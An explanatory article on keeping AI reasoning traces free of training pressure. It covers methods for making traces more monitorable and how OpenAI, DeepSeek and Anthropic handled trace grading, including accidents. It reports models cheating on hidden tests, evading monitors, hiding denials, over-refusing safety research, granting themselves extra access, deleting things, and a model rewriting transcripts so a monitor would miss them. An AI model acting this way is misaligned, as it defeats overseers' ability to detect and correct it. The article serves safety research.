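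In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues made the method a separate stage after ordinary training, with no reward for the task or for satisfying a monitor. They capped the reward for the most informative traces so that training would concentrate on the least informative ones. They also limited how far the model could change the answers it gave after a particular trace. Without this limit, the model could earn reward by developing a private code in which familiar words predict new behaviour.

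The hardest test used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and get past a monitor. Cheating here means passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones. The next table shows the effects of the full method and two alternatives.

| Model | Cheats | Solves the task | Cheating flagged | Other outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
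| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the limit on changed answers | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer traces instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The full method made traces about four and a half times as long, but rewarding length alone produced equally long traces that revealed little. Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the model writing different traces that led to honest code, rather than just describing its old cheating more openly.

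The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. By the same calculation as in the invented example, a clean trace lowers the estimated chance of cheating from about 27% to 19%. That helps a grader, but it doesn't justify accepting every output with a clean trace.

Another test used a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and to expect a monitor. Before the extra training, it denied the defect in 55.6% of cases where one existed, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After the training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

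The method also helped when nobody had damaged the traces first. A monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe, much as Chan and colleagues' annotators had. On three sets of harmful requests, the method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy from 64–68% to 70–75%.

A trace could earn this reward by containing an advance copy of the answer, which would give an ordinary grader no new information. Anwar and colleagues removed such copies and found that the monitor's results hardly changed. They also found that, in the coding and customer-support tests, the outputs more often did what the traces described.

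They have not established how well the gains persist under further training or when a model actively tries to evade monitoring. Several of the tests used models with only 7 billion parameters, and the method would take a lot of compute for agents because it has to compare alternatives across many steps. An informative trace can also be hard to read, and a monitor can misjudge even a clear one.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy doesn't score the trace. They train a model once and collect outputs that earned high and low rewards. Another model reads these and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours. The researchers add each guess to an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that most improves its reward. Then they start training again from the original model. They include the guess in the prompt for half of the outputs but train the model as if it hadn't been there, so that the model learns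 to mention what the reward really favours without being told.

The share of misbehaviour that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85% on average. Developers don't need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward, but they have to run training a second time, and the model usually still misbehaves. False alarms also increased, most of all on the scoring task. There, the monitor often flagged models that had been correctly trained to give equal scores, because their traces now described aiming for a tie regardless of response quality.

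## What rules have developers set, and were they kept?

OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep reasoning traces out of the rewards they use in training, but both disclosed in 2026 that graders had seen some traces by accident. Neither company has found clear evidence of harm, though their checks could have missed small effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, deliberately rewarded some properties of the trace.

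### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

In March 2025, OpenAI advised developers not to apply "strong optimization pressure" directly to the traces of frontier models, after finding that penalties from a trace monitor could teach a model to hide its cheating. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher quoted in the blogger Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, welcomed the advice and said Anthropic had stated the same policy. The word "strong" means the advice does not rule out milder pressure, and OpenAI had already published a method that applies some.

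OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to follow its safety policies:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policies. The model writes traces that refer to the policies, followed by answers.
3. A reward model with access to the policies scores these outputs, and OpenAI filters them by score.
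4. OpenAI removes the policies from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policies by itself.
5. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model supplies part of the reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take untraceable payments for a website. In its reasoning trace, the model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on illegal activity and decides to refuse.

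The outputs in step 3 include the traces. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, also describe the filter's reward model as acting on the prompt, trace and response together. A filter like this puts direct pressure on the trace, as explained in the section on hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether the reward model also sees the trace in step 5. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a commentary on the research paper, the researchers selected on traces only in fine-tuning and avoided doing so in reinforcement learning. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes the judge as scoring the model's responses. Both accounts fit OpenAI's description of the method as a mix of process and outcome supervision.

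Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with a history teacher who made pupils write a graded reflection on how they had done their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out original sources when they had used Wikipedia. A capable model could likewise come to treat its trace as graded work and misreport how it reached its answer.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it said that it could not train policy compliance onto the trace if the trace was to be useful for monitoring. Deliberative alignment, introduced three months later, seems to conflict with that statement, because it fine-tunes models on traces that discuss the policies and end in compliance. OpenAI may have meant only that it wouldn't reward compliant traces in reinforcement learning. Either way, a model trained on these examples has learned to cite policy, so a trace that does so is weaker evidence of good intentions than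 it would be from a model without that training.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that reasoning about safety doesn't guarantee a safe answer. They trained six small models on filtered traces from stronger ones, and the trained models still sometimes reasoned about safety and then gave an unsafe answer. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time.

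After an unsafe response, the trained model's activations tended to be closer to those of the original, untrained model than after a safe one. Choosing the response whose activations differed most from the original model's cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by about 11% and mathematics scores by about 8%.

### DeepSeek's separate rewards

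DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the correct markers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that human ideas of good reasoning might have limited what the model discovered. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

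For its successor, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. It then used several rewards, which read different parts of the output:

| Reward | What it reads | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Final answer | Mathematics, code and logic |
| Format | Markers around the trace | All tasks |
| Helpfulness | Final summary | General prompts |
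| Harmlessness | Trace and summary | Safety prompts |
| Language consistency | Trace | All tasks |

DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the summary alone to interfere less with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the whole output to catch risky, biased or harmful content anywhere. The harmlessness reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

This split keeps reward pressure off the trace on ordinary requests but applies it on the requests where a candid trace would be most useful for monitoring. Suppose a model considers disguising dangerous instructions as fiction and then refuses the request. If the safety reward model marks the whole output unsafe because of that thought, the model can get a higher reward by refusing without writing the thought down. It could also learn to stop having such thoughts, and the reward alone doesn't show which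 it has learned.

DeepSeek released the models for anyone to run, so it had a reason to care what the traces contained. It also used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them. If each step used 512 outputs, as in the first round, those 400 steps used about 205,000 outputs, only some of them on safety prompts.

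The language reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language. A 1,000-word trace with 100 words in the wrong language scores 0.9. If a right answer is worth 1, correcting those 100 words raises the expected reward as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a right answer. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced performance but kept it because people prefer readable traces. This reward also puts direct pressure on the trace, but it gives the model no obvious reason to hide anything and may make the trace easier for a monitor to read.

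### Anthropic's held-out monitors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, sets out a stricter rule. Anthropic doesn't train its models against monitors that read traces or activations, with two exceptions described below. It also doesn't train directly against the monitors it uses during reinforcement learning and after release, or against its alignment audits. A model trained to pass one of these checks might learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

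Anthropic fixes the problems that its monitors find, so the monitors still influence training indirectly. When a monitor finds a serious problem, Anthropic looks for the cause and builds a small fixed test that reproduces the problem. Developers try out remedies on that test, and the training examples come from a third source. Anthropic likens this procedure to the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets, with the monitors as the test set.

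One model refused too many requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in its safety data that had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It rebalanced the data without training on any safety research. This reduces the risk Korbak and colleagues described, that repeated repairs favour traces the monitor misses. It can't remove that risk, because Anthropic still chooses what to repair from what its monitors catch.

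Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves extra access or deleted things they shouldn't have. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model had less to gain from secretly breaking the rules.

Anthropic's tests of its monitoring show what could happen without the rule. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating that a key component of the monitoring reliably caught, to make the cheating harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every cheat would still have registered as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats would no longer have registered as severe. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against the monitor. A model trained against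 the monitor would get far more than 50 attempts, though it wouldn't normally see the monitor's reasoning.

The monitoring also missed some undisguised cheats. In one case, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

### What Anthropic's graders saw

One exception to the rule was deliberate. Some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters used to screen that data had access to the reasoning traces. Deliberative alignment includes a similar filtering step.

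The other exception was a technical error that gave the reward code, the software that calculates rewards, access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models trained on preferences. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

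The 8% counts episodes in which the trace was visible, whether or not it changed the reward. If a program extracts the final number and compares it with the right one, the trace has no effect on the reward. If a preference model scores the whole text, hesitation, rudeness or an admission of guessing might change the score. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the exposed episodes used each kind of grader, so outsiders can't tell how much direct pressure there was.

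Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason without writing the reasoning down. SHADE-Arena tests secrecy by giving a model a hidden side task to complete without being caught. In runs with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because it also affected Opus 4.6, the model's immediate predecessor, and Mythos Preview is much more capable in general.

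In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's traces on mathematics problems with paraphrases, and the model did just as well. If it had been hiding useful information in its exact wording, the paraphrases should have destroyed some of it and made the model do worse. The test can't show whether the model leaves things out, which is the more likely result when a grader dislikes what it reads.

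Anthropic already had "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Its safety case relies on a weaker claim, that the model can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about a subject without some of it appearing in the trace. The accident therefore weakened that case less than it would have if the case had relied on traces being complete and accurate.

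In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models' reasoning, with more jargon. The card's summary doesn't give a cause. The card also includes tests of how far the model can control its trace and how well monitors can use the trace, along with findings from the UK AI Security Institute.

### The earlier cases at Anthropic

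The April disclosure was not the first. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two others.

Claude Opus 4's reasoning traces were exposed to training signals, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid training on traces. METR, which evaluates AI models, helped to establish this. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, two months after Ladish's remark about Anthropic's policy, so people outside the company may have thought the rule was firmer than the one its developers were following.

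The other case was a separate technical error during the training of Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that after noticing this error, Anthropic should have changed its process so that traces could not reach the graders again. Instead, the larger error went unnoticed through the training of three models.

Redwood doesn't think these incidents represent Anthropic's safety work as a whole, since Anthropic's case for the safety of its models didn't depend much on readable traces. It worries about the same kind of carelessness with more capable models. If a developer wrongly believes it has kept a test out of training, the test can falsely reassure people who have no reason to distrust it.

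### OpenAI's accidental grading

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of this pressure. OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect when graders receive traces, run it on past training and found that AI graders had received traces during the training of some recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs.

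Redwood Research read a draft of OpenAI's account and reviewed the evidence, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions. OpenAI's argument that the traces remained useful has two main parts.

OpenAI compared the scores graders gave with and without the trace. The two sets agreed about as often as scores from two answer-only graders with slightly different instructions, so OpenAI could not easily measure any effect of seeing the trace.

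OpenAI's standard monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's traces are to a monitor, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

These results make a large effect unlikely, but Redwood points out that both could miss a small one. If answer-only graders with different instructions disagreed on, say, 3% of outputs, it would be hard to notice if seeing the trace changed the verdict in another 1%. The monitorability score covers many kinds of behaviour, so it could stay the same even if a model stopped making one rare kind of statement.

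In Redwood's example from the last section, the grader penalises only the one trace in 1,000 that mentions a harmful goal, such as seeking power. Since the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs, the share of all outputs that receive this penalty is

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be a slip.) In a run of 100 million outputs, the model would still receive 1,500 penalties, all for the same kind of statement, while the grader comparison showed a difference in only 0.1% of cases.

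In another of Redwood's scenarios, the grader mostly ignores the trace, but 1% of the time the trace shifts the score by one point out of ten. Redwood expects that any dangerous damage from this weak, general pressure would probably show in the monitorability score, though the rare, targeted penalty is harder to rule out.

OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning traces. All but one applied that pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had. Redwood would like to see similar experiments that test whether a model mentions bad intentions.

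Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It sees about a 3% chance that the accident taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even then, their traces would probably reveal a harmful action when they attempted one. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence about the models' aims, which might have warned them before any attempt.

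The case also relies on the reader's trust in OpenAI. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the power-seeking example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They also didn't publish the total amount of training, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers this the most important missing fact. It finds the argument very reasonable if the omissions are harmless, but says it would not convince anyone who assumed that OpenAI was choosing its evidence to reassure people.

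### Two checks a developer can run

A developer can test directly whether a trace affects the reward. In the test that Redwood suggests, the developer takes a random output, changes the trace, keeps everything else the same and runs the reward code again. If r(x, c, y) is the original reward for prompt x, trace c and answer y, and c′ is the replacement trace, the change is

Δ = r(x, c′, y) − r(x, c, y)

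In the date example, the developer might keep the answer "14 days" and replace a careful calculation with "I guessed 14 and didn't check". If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the trace is influencing the grader. For a program that checks only the answer, Δ is always zero.

AI graders can give different scores to identical text, so the developer also needs to score some unchanged outputs twice. Suppose a grader's scores on a ten-point scale vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, and the trace lowers the score by one point in 1% of cases. The average change is only 0.01 points. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the developer would need about 80,000 pairs for the average change to be twice its standard error:

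(2 × 1.41 / 0.01)² ≈ 80,000

The trace can also affect scores without changing the average if it raises some and lowers others. The developer should therefore check whether scores vary more when the trace changes than across repeated runs of the same input.

The choice of replacement trace matters at least as much as the number of tests. If a grader penalises only mentions of power-seeking, swapping one harmless trace for another would almost never reveal the penalty. Inserting such a mention into every replacement trace would test for it directly, and a few hundred pairs might be enough if the penalty were large. But the developer would have to think of the right statement first, and the test can't show how often the policy makes that statement in training.

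The other check is to read what the graders receive. If a share f of inputs wrongly contain the trace, a random sample of n inputs includes at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This table applies the formula to three fault rates from the incidents above:

| Share of inputs with a visible trace | Chance that 100 inputs reveal it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | More than 99.9% | 36 |
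| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Someone who read a hundred inputs and knew to look for traces would almost certainly have found the error in Mythos Preview's training. Redwood estimates that someone could have found it in a few hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It thinks one person could have built a process in a couple of weeks that caught such errors fairly reliably before training. Both estimates are an outsider's guesses about Anthropic's systems, but the arithmetic supports the first.

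The earlier Opus 4.6 error would almost certainly have gone undetected, but a targeted search would have been more effective because the error occurred near the end of training. If all the faulty inputs fell within the last 1% of training, up to 1% of the inputs in that part were faulty, and 100 samples from it would have had up to a 63% chance of including one. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to such influential stages.

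Random sampling also doesn't account for how these faults probably arise. Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic build training tasks separately and that any of them can pass the trace to a grader by mistake. If a fault affects every episode of a task, reading one grader input from each task will find it, however rare the task is. The swap test could automatically check every new task for these faults before the task enters training.

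### Spillover and inheritance

Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidents like these. It thinks spillover from rewards on answers and habits inherited from earlier models could easily have a greater effect on OpenAI's traces than the small share of accidental grading.

The argument for spillover rests partly on scale. A reward on answers applies in nearly every episode, while the accidents exposed traces in 8% of episodes at Anthropic and 1.5% at OpenAI. If the effects simply add up, spillover would outweigh the accident if it were more than 8% as strong per episode as direct pressure on traces at Anthropic, or more than 1.5% as strong at OpenAI. Nobody has published these strengths for a frontier model. The comparison also leaves out differences in what gets punished, since a grader that reads traces can punish an admission that never appears in an answer.

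Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood currently guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely due to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the accidents. He suggests that Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so training that improves answers also shapes the traces. The fine-tuning examples may also show models clearly reasoning about something without writing it down. His guess isn't based on a controlled comparison.

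Anthropic's own account gives some support to the argument about inheritance. Anthropic says it doesn't generally train models in ways that would directly reward traces for looking a particular way. The main indirect incentive it knows of is that Mythos Preview learned early in training from the transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

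OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of previous ones. Redwood expects flaws passed on this way to be hard to fix, because OpenAI may struggle to find out what shaped the older models' traces. Correcting the reward code after an accident stops the direct pressure, but the developer may still train new models on transcripts the affected model has already written.
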